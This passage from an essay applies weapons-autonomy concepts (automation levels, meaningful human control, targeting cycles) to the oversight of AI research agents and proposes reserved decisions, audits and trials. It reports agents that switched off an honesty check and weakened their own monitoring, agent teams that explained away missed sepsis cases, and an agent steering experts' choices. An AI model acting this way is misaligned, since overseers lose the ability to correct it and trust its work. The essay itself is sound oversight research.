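The overseer of the leaked evaluation, who had a two-page summary and a button, had less control than Wen and colleagues on all four conditions. Wen and colleagues could follow the agents' methods, and found that understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. They had time to examine the results because no work was waiting for their approval. They could discard a bad method before anyone used it, and they put their names on the paper.

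The level "AI leads, human approves" describes a division of labour. It applies both to an overseer who has checked the training data against the test questions and to one who understands nothing and approves everything. A level therefore does not directly show whether the overseer meets the knowledge condition. It also does not settle responsibility, because the person who approves may not be someone who can rightly answer for the outcome.

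Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers time and intervention in slightly more detail. At level 5 a person can refuse before anything happens, and at level 6 they can refuse until a deadline, but neither level specifies how long they have. From level 7 upwards, people can correct the machine only after it has acted, though that may be soon enough if its findings are quarantined before use. People may therefore have more control over a level 7 agent working inside a quarantine than over a level 5 agent whose results go straight into the training recipe.

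The levels don't cover some of what a supervisor needs because it concerns the machine's design. PetroWiki, a petroleum engineers' reference site that cites both older scales, adds that automation should never fail silently and that designers must assume operators will come to rely on it. A system could break both rules at almost any level.

### The case for abandoning levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that the levels direct attention to the computer when the capability comes from the computer and its operators working together. The levels also suggest that a system has one level at a time, but a drone may keep itself stable without help while one person picks its route and another decides whether it fires. And because the levels are ranked, developers may treat a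 higher level as progress even if the mission doesn't need it.

The board proposed instead describing which functions belong to the machine and which to people at each rank, how this division changes during a mission, and what the designers gave up to get it. For the April project, such a description would be more useful than the figure 2.2 because it would show that people were in charge at the beginning and the end, and agents for the five days between.

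Parasuraman and colleagues and Epoch AI rate each function separately, which addresses the complaint about using a single level. The complaint about cooperation remains, because even sixty separate ratings would not measure whether the people and the agents work well together. Organisations that publish ratings also tend to add them back up into a single score.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that such totals can be misleading, because people may still take part in most of a company's work on average while AI already leads every task in one line of research. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with 20 tasks each, and AI leads 52 of the 200 tasks, or 26%. If those 52 tasks are spread evenly, AI leads about five in each line, and people do a lot of the work in all ten. But AI could also lead all 40 tasks in two lines and 12 tasks across the other eight. The company would report 26% in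 both cases, although in the second case people in two of the lines only make requests and approve results.

A breakdown by type of task might not reveal this, because one line of research includes many types. Anthropic's sample has about 40 tasks for each of its 378 most specific categories, so a small, fully AI-led project might add only one or two tasks to each category it touches and barely change the results. Anthropic states that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured, but the core of an individual project could still look like the one in April. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report levels for each type of task and flag every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks.

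The list of tasks can also have gaps. Pistillo and colleagues note that Epoch AI's list covers decisions such as which experiment to run next and what goes into the main model, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A similar list might not include switching off an old honesty check, something agents did in the leaked evaluation.

### Levels as a signal to look closer

Most of these criticisms concern what a level means at one moment, and levels are more reliable for tracking change. If a grader always rates half a level too high, the errors largely cancel when the same grader rates the same tasks six months later. The rise in AI-led work at Anthropic from under 1% to 26% is too steep to be explained by the definitions alone, though the cut-off probably exaggerates it. A task that moves from just below "leads" to just above it adds as much to the total as one in which AI previously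 had no part. The two figures would also be hard to compare if a newer Claude, with different standards, had rated the later one.

Forecasters often extrapolate from computing power or benchmark scores because these are easy to measure. Epoch AI intends a list of tasks to show which parts of AI research a rising score doesn't cover. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report their level of automation.

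Levels can also trigger rules, which need a definite threshold, even a crude one. A company could require an outside audit of any line of research once AI leads every task in it. Reaching that level would justify a check even without proof that control had failed. Pistillo and colleagues would combine the level with a measure of what agents can do without permission, such as how much compute they may use. This addition is sensible because an agent that makes code run faster and one that redesigns its successor could both be at level 4.

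People can disagree about whether a company has reached a threshold, however. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make that judgement only because it had access to a private version of the report and a lot of unpublished data. With a less clear-cut measure and no outside assessor, the company alone would decide whether it had crossed its own threshold.

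A company that dislikes a rule may also arrange its work to stay below the threshold. If an audit is due when AI leads all 20 tasks in a line of research, a manager can avoid it by keeping one trivial task at level 3, perhaps by having a person assemble the final report from pieces the agents wrote. Setting the trigger at 16 of the 20 tasks would make this harder, as would auditing a few lines of research at random, whatever their level.

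## Control spread across an organisation

A level of automation describes how people and machines divide one task, but what an organisation does depends on many tasks. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied targeting for two Dutch ministries, makes this point about armed forces in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Ekelhof compares the idea of meaningful human control with military practice and concludes that this idea is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. On this view, control over force lies in the whole process of choosing and attacking targets, not in the moment of firing.

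In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof had already questioned the assumption that people meaningfully control ordinary manned weapons because an operator handles them directly. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through thick cloud never sees the target. Other people chose the building, picked the bomb and estimated how many civilians were nearby. The pilot can still turn back, but has little independent information that would give them a reason to. If meaningful control depended on the pilot's own judgement at the moment of release, a lot of ordinary bombing would not qualify.

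### The six phases of NATO targeting

NATO doctrine divides the joint targeting cycle into six phases. In the first, political leaders set the aims and limits of a campaign, and the commander turns them into objectives and guidance. In the second, target development, intelligence staff propose targets and check that each is lawful and worth attacking. In the third, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapon would have the desired effect and how much harm it might do to civilians.

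In the fourth phase, the commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves targets and assigns them to units. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* also gives the commander the decision to use an autonomous weapon in a particular operation. In the fifth phase, the unit plans its mission, checks that the information is still current, and attacks or breaks off. In the sixth, analysts assess what the attack achieved, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

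An autonomous weapon seems less radical from this perspective, because it takes over part of the fifth phase and leaves the other five to people. But a weapon that searches a wide area for its own targets also does part of the second phase. Staff can then approve only a type of target, such as radar transmitters, and nobody checks the specific target. Ekelhof's account mainly describes how armed forces work. It shows that pilots often have little control, which could be a reason to accept less control over autonomous weapons or to demand more control over bombing.

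### A research cycle

AI research has no official equivalent of the targeting cycle, but its decisions fall into a similar order. The last column of the table suggests which of them a company might treat as non-delegable, or reserved for people however capable its AI systems are.

| Phase | What somebody has to decide | Who might decide | What to reserve for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | What the research is for and which risks are unacceptable | Chief executive, board, safety committee | All of it |
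| Choosing questions | Which problems to study and which to drop | Research leads, with proposals from agents | The division of resources between safety and capabilities |
| Choosing methods and agents | Measures, data, models and permissions | Researchers and agents | Permissions, and the measures behind major decisions |
| Committing compute | Whether to start or enlarge an expensive run | Senior managers | Runs above a set size |
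| Running | The next step, and whether to pause | Agents, with an overseer on call | Any weakening of the monitoring |
| Assessing | Whether to adopt a finding or release a model | A named overseer or a committee | Releases, changes to the main training recipe, removal of safeguards |

In the last phase of the research cycle, the people who judge what the work achieved also decide whether to rely on its findings. They combine two military roles, assessing a strike's results and deciding whether to fire, because a finding does harm only when someone relies on it.

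AutoResearch runs about a hundred experiments a night, which is too fast for people to take part in each round. In practice, they control the aims, the measure of success and the decision to use the results.

### Apollo Research's list of reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decision in AI research. Direction-setting means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving go/no-go decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong. Chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other senior people currently give this approval.

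Companies have not made clear which of these decisions they will keep in human hands. In a stock-market filing of November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that it was considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions", but did not specify which. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a government body could draw up a general list. Their candidates include:

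- approving a costly training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
- using a saved version of a model as the basis for further development
- approving, delaying or pausing work because of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

They also want companies to disclose how they ensure that the people who approve these decisions use their own judgement, and to report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision. By that standard, OpenAI would already have a case to disclose, since its agents weakened their own monitoring in 2026.

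Some of the items need a threshold. If each of 30,000 agents asked once a week to scale up an experiment and each approval took five minutes, the approvals would take 2,500 hours a week, or more than sixty people working full time. Those people would soon approve requests out of habit. A company that reserved only the largest one in a thousand of these requests would have 30 a week to review, and could spend an afternoon on each.

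Pistillo and colleagues also mention shutting down agents and training runs as decisions a company might reserve for humans. This makes sense for permanent shutdowns, because an agent with the wrong goals could use that power to end a safety project. Reserving temporary pauses would be a mistake, because they may be urgent and are usually easy to reverse.

Setting research direction isn't on the reserved list because Pistillo and colleagues treat it as something to measure rather than reserve, though they still consider it dangerous to hand over to agents. An agent that sets the direction could steer a company towards kinds of models that are harder to monitor, or fill the safety team's schedule with useless experiments, and no single approval would look wrong. A company can let agents propose most research questions, but there is a good case for adding the overall aims and the share of compute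 for safety to the reserved list.

### Who decides when a person approves

Reserving a decision for people doesn't ensure that they really make it. Pistillo and colleagues cite economic research on organisations, which finds that people who approve proposals tend to ratify whatever their subordinates submit. They also cite the trial in which people followed their agent's secret preference 86% of the time.

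Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that, when experts work with agents, the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an action. Each analysed data from an invented farming cooperative with a Claude agent's help, then recommended whether to extend an advice programme to all farms or end it.

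*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts faced, each with two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. They could compare the farms' levels of output or the changes in output over time. They could cover all member farms or only the enrolled ones, and weight farms by production or count each equally. For each choice, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would argue for. The agent had to argue honestly and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

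A coin flip decided which of two options the agent favoured. On average, the analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points. Both figures would have been 50% if the agent had had no influence. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Those who already had a view gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

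The 86% figure covers only the four choices of method, so it is weaker evidence about authorisation than it first appears. The final recommendation is much closer to a go/no-go decision, and the agent's lean shifted it by only 17 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.069). However, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. If it holds up, the agent influenced the outcome mostly through the choices of method.

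This fits Ekelhof's view of control well. The analysts signed the recommendation, but much of it depended on choices in the third phase that many of them had barely considered. A company that reserved only the final approval for a person could lose control in the same way, even if that person sincerely believed the decision was their own.

The trial had only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts were new to farming. The agent was also instructed to take sides. But agents without such instructions have preferences too. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

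Following the agent was reasonable, since both options were defensible. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Keeping agents out of decisions about method would therefore be a poor remedy. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask people for their own view first or present the best case for each option. According to KIberblick, they also advise organisations to decide which choices need independent judgement and to set aside time for them.

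### When several checks are weaker than one

With people in all six phases, a mistake has to get past several of them. Suppose a reviewer who looks properly misses a particular flaw 20% of the time. If four reviewers all look properly and their mistakes are independent, all four miss it 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time.

Each reviewer may rely on the others to catch flaws. If all four review carefully only a quarter of the time, each catches a flaw 20% of the time, and 0.8⁴ = 41% of flaws get past them all, twice as many as one diligent reviewer would miss. To do better than one diligent reviewer, each of the four has to review carefully more than about 40% of the time.

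The outdated target entry for the school in Minab passed through several layers of this kind. In the leaked evaluation, the overseer relied on the agents to keep the test questions separate, and the agents that switched off the old honesty check relied on the overseer's approval.

An organisation may also have fewer independent layers of control than it seems to. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave important decisions to a handful of people with few checks on them. If the same executive sets the aims, commits the compute and approves the release, those three steps amount to one check. Reviewers who use the same model are not independent either, and IT之家 reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues fear a false consensus when many teams share a model with the same default preferences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli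 and colleagues (2026), adds that people may struggle to verify an oversight system made up of AI.

Spreading out control can also push the work onto whoever comes last. Mitchell and colleagues think the people who build, deploy and use an agent should share oversight, but find that nearly all of it currently falls on users.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

People tend to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI agents. They gave identical tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of one project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight modules, and the coders could not contact one another directly.

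In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to catch 95% of cases. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, the average cost would then be at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

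Teams of agents usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, a team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and small for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

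The transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why teams scored lower than single agents. Agents in teams tested the whole program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat it as someone else's job or explain it away. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after allowing for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility could therefore account for about 84% of the gap. The evidence was much weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

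Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review all the work. None of these closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close it either, but a group chat helped the more capable models somewhat.

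In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. The two parts seem to help in different ways. The lead made it more likely that someone tested the program and fixed the problems they found, while the specification hardly affected testing but made the agents more cautious in general. A similar remedy, with an "ethics lead" outside the normal chain of delegation, worked in a third set of tasks, where teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients.

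The findings apply quite directly to AI research agents, which also work in teams on parts of a larger job, but they are weaker evidence about people. The idea of diffusion of responsibility came from studies of people, including research on bystanders in emergencies and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, so finding it in agents trained on human writing is not independent evidence about human institutions. Srinivasan and colleagues tested no human teams. They point out that agents learn to follow instructions closely, which may be part of why agents stay within their own module. People have wider motives, talk informally and remember past failures, but they also have careers to protect and may be more reluctant than an agent to interfere with a colleague's work.

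A company could still reasonably try the same remedy with people, because it is inexpensive. For each important result, one person could have the job of checking how the parts fit together and the authority to stop any of them. The authority matters more than the title, because a safety lead who needs permission from six managers will be in much the same position as the coders who noticed missing patients and left the problem to someone else.

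### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outside assessors can add oversight that doesn't depend on the company's own managers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope.

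Both companies let the assessors publish their findings, within limits. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. These limits are understandable, since a report could reveal how to build a better model or get around a safeguard, but redactions can also remove what outsiders most need to know, as in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues add that a plan to verify how much compute the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through that assessment. They conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run. They work at Apollo, so they have some stake in the matter, but the dropped plan is a good example of the problem.

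The comparison with banks is also weakened by a difference in legal power. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR has no such authority. A law could provide some of it. California approved a law on independent verification organisations in September 2026, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would also provide for them.

An outside layer of oversight can also diffuse responsibility. Staff may check less carefully because METR is on site, while METR relies on logs and monitors that the staff maintain. To prevent this, the company and the assessors would have to agree in writing on who checks what, including what the assessors will not check.

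Six full-time assessors can't follow 30,000 agents, but they could follow the reserved decisions. If a company made 40 of these in a quarter, the assessors would have about 78 hours for each. That is enough time to ask who chose the measures, which options the agents had left out, and whether the person who approved the decision had formed a view before reading the agents' recommendation. The assessors would need to see rejected proposals and early drafts as well as the final decision, and a company may be more reluctant to show the proposals and drafts.

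## Whether the weapons criteria help or mislead when applied to research

Assessors and overseers can be present at every important decision without improving any of them. The case for borrowing the weapons criteria starts from this difference between presence and control. It has three premises: that "human in the loop" describes only a person's place in the process, that the weapons debate has worked out what that person must be able to do, and that companies can turn the resulting conditions into tests for research oversight. It also assumes that overseers who pass the tests let fewer false findings through.

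### From a position to a capacity

DiNapoli, the US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop talking about people being "in the loop" because the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of their involvement. Someone who is asleep is in the loop as much as someone who is awake. The phrase also doesn't distinguish people who are there to correct the machine's errors from those who are there to slow it down, take the blame or keep their jobs.

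A person's position is also hard to locate because it depends on where the loop is drawn. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The overseer of the leaked evaluation set the question and approved the answer, so they were in the loop of the project but outside the loop of each experiment. A company can therefore put a person in the loop by choosing where to draw it, so the first premise seems right.

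The second is weaker, because the weapons debate never settled on one list of criteria. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) extend meaningful human control to AI in general and describe it as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, but they concede that it has no universally accepted definition. DiNapoli's test is whether "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". DiNapoli deliberately leaves out a power to intervene during operation, because armies already use defensive weapons that act too fast for a human to intervene.

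But a company needs a good list of the ways supervision can be empty, not a settled legal standard, and even a disputed list can serve that purpose. It also helps that Passi and Singh independently arrived at similar conditions through fieldwork in a biology laboratory.

The conditions are fairly easy to turn into tests. Comprehension audits test knowledge, and recall drills test intervention. For deliberation, a manager can compare the time an overseer had with the time the necessary checks take. For responsibility, the test is whether the person who signed could have refused. An overseer might fail one test and pass the others. Each failure calls for a different remedy, so a company that knows only that a human was in the loop can't tell what to fix.

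### A phrase that opponents can share

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, notes that the phrase is immensely popular but nobody agrees on what it requires. One state might take it to mean that an informed person approves each action, another that an operator can veto actions, and a third that people wrote the original program. *Magnifying human confusion*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, reports that it was still the preferred term at a Vienna conference that drew representatives from over 140 countries.

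The leaked evaluation was under meaningful human control on the veto reading, because the overseer could have said no, and on the programming reading, because people had built and instructed the agents. It fails only if the approval has to be informed. A company could therefore sincerely adopt the phrase "meaningful human control" without changing anything it does.

Crootof thinks the vagueness of "meaningful human control" may be a strength. States often agree on a loose principle first and work out its meaning later. For example, the law of war bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and governments still argue about borderline cases. When campaigners argued that this rule already covered anti-personnel mines, the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, are not unlawful as such. DiNapoli compares meaningful human control to negligence law's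 "reasonable person" standard, which is also vague and still useful.

This defence works less well inside an AI company. Governments with opposed interests dispute the meaning of a treaty, and courts decide what a reasonable person would have done. But the same managers at a company may write the rule, apply it and judge whether they have complied, so the vagueness mostly benefits them.

A better reply is to drop the phrase "meaningful human control" and keep the conditions. The African Group of states told the UN experts that the name is unimportant and that "what matters is the substance and standards of that control", as quoted in the European Society of International Law's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*. Crootof warns that adding detail will not end the argument, because states will then dispute what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper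 training". Research overseers can sometimes avoid that dispute by stating the condition as a specific fact, such as that the overseer has seen a comparison of the test questions with the training data. A list of such facts covers only familiar errors, so a company would still need the vaguer condition for unfamiliar ones.

### Levels that came from law and dignity

Amoroso and Tamburrini base the weapons criteria on the law of war, accountability and human dignity. The arguments from law and dignity mostly don't apply to research, so it is much harder to say how much knowledge or time is enough.

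The accountability criterion applies to research too, but human control alone doesn't secure accountability. Crootof points out that international criminal law requires wilful action, so if a well-tested weapon did something terrible that nobody intended, even a well-informed operator would not be liable. Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", under which states would compensate victims. A similar rule could make AI companies pay for harm from a badly checked model without requiring proof of which overseer was careless. It would also give the companies a financial reason to work out how much checking is enough.

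Research could also borrow Crootof's "interpretive floor", the principle that human control should add to the existing protections for civilians and soldiers, and that states should reject any definition that increases the danger to either for the sake of more control. For example, a commander may have to choose between a piloted bomber, which keeps a person closer to the decision, and a precision-guided munition, which may be safer for both sides.

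The equivalent requirement in research would be that no rule about human control should let through more harmful errors than the arrangement it replaces. Comparing 1,000 test questions with a million training examples by hand would involve people more than running a script, but it would be absurd. This requirement makes the absence of legal and dignity-based grounds for control less of a problem, because people can judge how much control is enough by whether it prevents harm from false findings. This standard is less definite than a legal duty, since people have to estimate the harm.

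### Checks that machines do better

The floor leads to a more serious objection. The weapons criteria focus on a person's decision, but a company that wants fewer false findings might do better to spend its money on AI checkers. DiNapoli answers a version of this objection for weapons by pointing out that a conductor need not play every instrument. That comparison works only if the overseer can notice errors the way a conductor hears a wrong note, and overseers will often need a machine to reveal errors such as a leaked test question.

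Li and colleagues divide the work more usefully. They would automate routine checks once people have validated them, and reserve for people the authority to set and revise the standards. Their arithmetic shows why the checks have to be automatic. If each step of a task is correct with probability *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, a run of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability *p*ᴸ. To keep this above a target *τ*, checks can be at most

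*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*

steps apart, rounded down. For steps that are 99% reliable and a target of 90%, that means a check every ten steps. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would need 100 checks, and at five minutes each they would take a person more than eight hours. Every agent would need its own full-time checker. A person can still decide that 90% is the right target and what counts as a correct step.

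Giving a person the final decision can do harm. Suppose an AI checker rejects 90% of false findings, and an overseer under pressure overrules one in five of those rejections. Then only 72% of false findings are kept out, unless the overseer also catches some that the checker missed. If the overseer could block findings the checker had passed, but could not release blocked ones without new evidence, human involvement could only raise the 90%. An overseer who caught 60% of what the checker missed would bring the total to 96%. However, more of the sound findings would also be blocked.

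The objection is right about who should do most of the checking, but the conditions still apply because someone has to know what the checker misses and be able to act on it. The criteria would mislead a company that read them as requiring a person to judge every result.

### Approval by someone who can change nothing

A company might also use the criteria to make powerless supervision look respectable. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person to tick a box, giving an automated process a "veneer of human oversight".

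According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Israel's Lavender system produced tens of thousands of potential human targets early in the war in Gaza, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. At that pace, an operator who approved every target would authorise 180 an hour, and at the reported error rate of 10%, about 18 of them would be wrong. A human made each decision, so the process would have satisfied a rule that required only human approval.

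People in such positions can still be blamed. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that the Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system made the crew's errors more likely. According to one news report, nobody who developed or deployed that system faced known consequences.

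Defenders of the criteria can fairly reply that Article 36 and others proposed them to expose this kind of arrangement. Twenty seconds per target fails any serious deliberation condition. Critics can also check a company's promise to meet four testable conditions more easily than a promise to keep a human in the loop. But this reply depends on someone outside the company doing the checking. If a company certifies its own overseers, the more demanding standard may just make its oversight look better without improving it.

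A refusal drill would be one inexpensive test of an overseer's power. The overseer refuses a sound but unimportant result without telling colleagues it is a drill, and an auditor watches what happens. If another manager soon approves the result, or agents keep using it, the overseer has only the appearance of authority.

### The leaked evaluation under three other standards

Companies could use any of three other standards instead. The first is scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to extend limited human judgement. In one of these methods, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. The second is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The third is the American military's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

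| Standard | What it would ask for | Would the leak come to light? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weapons conditions | An overseer who understands the evidence, has time, can stop its use and can answer for it | Probably, if the overseer knows that shared stores can contain test questions | How much of each is enough |
| Scalable oversight by debate | An AI critic that tries to refute the result | Probably, if the critic can read the training data | Who stops agents from using the result meanwhile |
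| Safety case | A written argument for each safety-relevant use | Yes, if the argument has to show that the test was clean | Findings that nobody connects with a safety decision |
| "Appropriate" judgement | A level of judgement the organisation considers suitable | Not from the wording alone | Almost everything about the level |

In a debate, the critic would only need to show the overseer a few test questions next to identical training examples. The overseer could confirm the match in seconds, even if they could never have found it alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, provides some evidence that debates help. People who judged debates about stories they had not read were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without a debate. But if neither debater can see the shared store, they may argue at length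 about a number that looks legitimate. A debate also wouldn't stop a fourth group of agents from switching off the old honesty check an hour before the debate.

A safety case would start from the most dangerous use. To justify removing the old check, its author would have to argue that the new method reduces deception, that the test measures deception, that the model had not trained on the test questions, and that the old check caught nothing else. The author would notice the gap when looking for evidence on the training data, but could also leave that step out or fill it in carelessly. A British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

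The American wording is the least demanding. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), designers must "allow" people to exercise appropriate judgement, and the overseer's software did allow it. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An overseer who read two pages honestly and found nothing odd might well meet that standard.

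The accompanying procedures are stricter than the wording. Senior officials must generally approve a weapon again if its algorithms or intended missions change substantially. A company with a similar rule would have sent both the new training recipe and the removal of the honesty check to senior people for approval. A bill drafted in the U.S. Senate (2026) would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons after deployment. Similar monitoring of research might have revealed the false finding later, when models trained with the new recipe turned out to be no more honest.

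Debate and safety cases can give an overseer the necessary knowledge, so they are compatible with the four conditions, which add that the knowledge must arrive in time, reach someone with the power to act, and leave that person answerable. The American wording does compete with the conditions, because it lets the organisation decide what level of human judgment is appropriate. It could still work for a company that fixed the level for each kind of decision in advance and let outsiders see it. The Lieber Institute article suggests something close to this for weapons, with minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions, and warns that the flexible standard may otherwise become "more formal than substantive".

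### Evidence that would settle the matter

A randomised trial could test the conditions directly. Researchers would prepare agent-written results, plant errors in some of them, and assign overseers at random to two groups. The first group would approve results as companies do now. Overseers in the second would first have to pass a test of understanding, and would then have a minimum time to review each result, the power to hold it back, and personal responsibility for it. In a third arm, an AI checker would review the results with no overseer. Researchers would count the false findings approved, the sound findings refused, and the hours spent in each arm.

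Such a trial does not need to be huge. Suppose ordinary approval misses 40% of the planted errors and the conditions reduce this to 25%. Each group would need to judge about 150 flawed results for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number would be higher in practice, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

Most of the existing evidence covers parts of meaningful human control separately. Shen and Tamkin measured what programmers understood, not how many errors they let through. The analysts in the farming trial were free to reject their agent's methods but rarely did, so authority by itself may achieve little. The safety lead in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues had both responsibility and the power to intervene, but it was a machine rather than a human.

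Accidents are even harder to interpret. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had too little time, poor information and the wrong training. An inquiry can identify all three problems, but not which of them, if fixed, would have saved the airmen.

A trial that varied the conditions separately could show this. If the test of understanding reduced errors and the minimum time didn't reduce them further, a company could stop imposing delays on overseers who had passed the test. If the AI checker did best alone, the case for having a person approve each result would be weak, at least for errors like the planted ones. That result would be weaker evidence about errors nobody had thought to plant, which are the errors people most want a human overseer to catch.
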